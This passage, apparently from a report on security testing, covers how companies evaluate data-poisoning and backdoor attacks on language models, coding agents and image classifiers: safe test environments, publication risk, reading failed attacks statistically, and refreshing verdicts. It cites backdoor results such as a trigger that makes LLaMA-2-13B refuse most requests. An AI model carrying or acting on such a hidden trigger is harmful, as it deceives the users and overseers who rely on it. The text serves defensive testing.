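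Even one extra pretraining run may not be feasible for a large language model. A company can instead poison only the fine-tuning stage or use a smaller model. It should report which it did, because results from a smaller model may not apply to the large one. Attacks and defences are easier to reproduce when source code is available. Abad and colleagues found source code for about 80% of the defence papers they reviewed.

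A live test can harm people who never agreed to take part. A sticker on a public stop sign could mislead a stranger's car, and poison placed in a public dataset could end up in models the tester has never heard of. Testers can often measure access without attacking anyone, as Carlini and colleagues did with expired domains and Wikipedia. They can test a physical trigger on a closed road. For an agent, they can use a computer with no network connection and replace the harmful program with one that only writes a line to a log.

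Companies can usually do such work in an experimentation zone, where developers try out models and settings. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe how developers separate this zone from the production zone that serves customers. The company should keep a poisoned model in the experimentation zone, give it a name that nobody could mistake for a release, and delete it after the test.

Publication raises a similar problem. Tajalli and colleagues released backdoored image classifiers and poisoned data so that others could check their measurements. The risk is small for a network that sorts tiny pictures into ten classes. A capable coding agent with a working backdoor is more dangerous, because strangers might adapt it and pass it on without warning that it has a backdoor. In that case, researchers can publish the completed reporting table and give the model only to people who need to verify the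 results.

### When an attack fails the test

A failed test shows that one implementation did not work under one set of conditions. Tajalli and colleagues tested the Adap-Patch attack on CIFAR-10 and found an ASR of 30.1% at a poisoning rate of 5%, but 92.2% at 0.3%. A tester who tried only the higher rate would probably have dismissed the attack. On the other three datasets, the higher rate worked better, and at 0.3% the ASR never reached 3%. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of this pattern, but a tester could not have guessed the best rate from one experiment.

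The payload can make as much difference. In *BackdoorLLM*, one trigger made LLaMA-2-13B refuse to answer 93% of the time but express the attacker's chosen sentiment only 13%.

A few failures are also weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If the backdoor fails to form in five independent training runs, the 95% upper bound on the share of runs in which it would form is 45%, by the same calculation as for a clean scan of models. To bring the bound below 5%, a tester would need 59 failures in a row. An attacker who can reach 20 companies might be satisfied with a success rate far below 45%.

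The tester should therefore give the attack a fair chance by letting its designer, or someone equally skilled, adjust it using everything the threat model allows, including surrogate data and practice models. When some attacks reproduced for the vertical federated learning benchmark performed worse than the original papers had reported, the benchmark researchers asked the original authors for help. The benchmark researchers concluded that the existing attacks were impractical because all of them relied on knowledge that a real participant would not have. They also warned that this did not make the systems safe, since the existing defences had serious weaknesses.

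A verdict can also become outdated when someone finds a method that takes fewer resources or corrects an assumption. A careful reviewer who used the old assumption that 0.1% of the training text must be poisoned would have overestimated the poison needed for the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model by a factor of about 600. The verdict should therefore name the attack, the pipeline version and the date, and the company should repeat the test when an important assumption changes.
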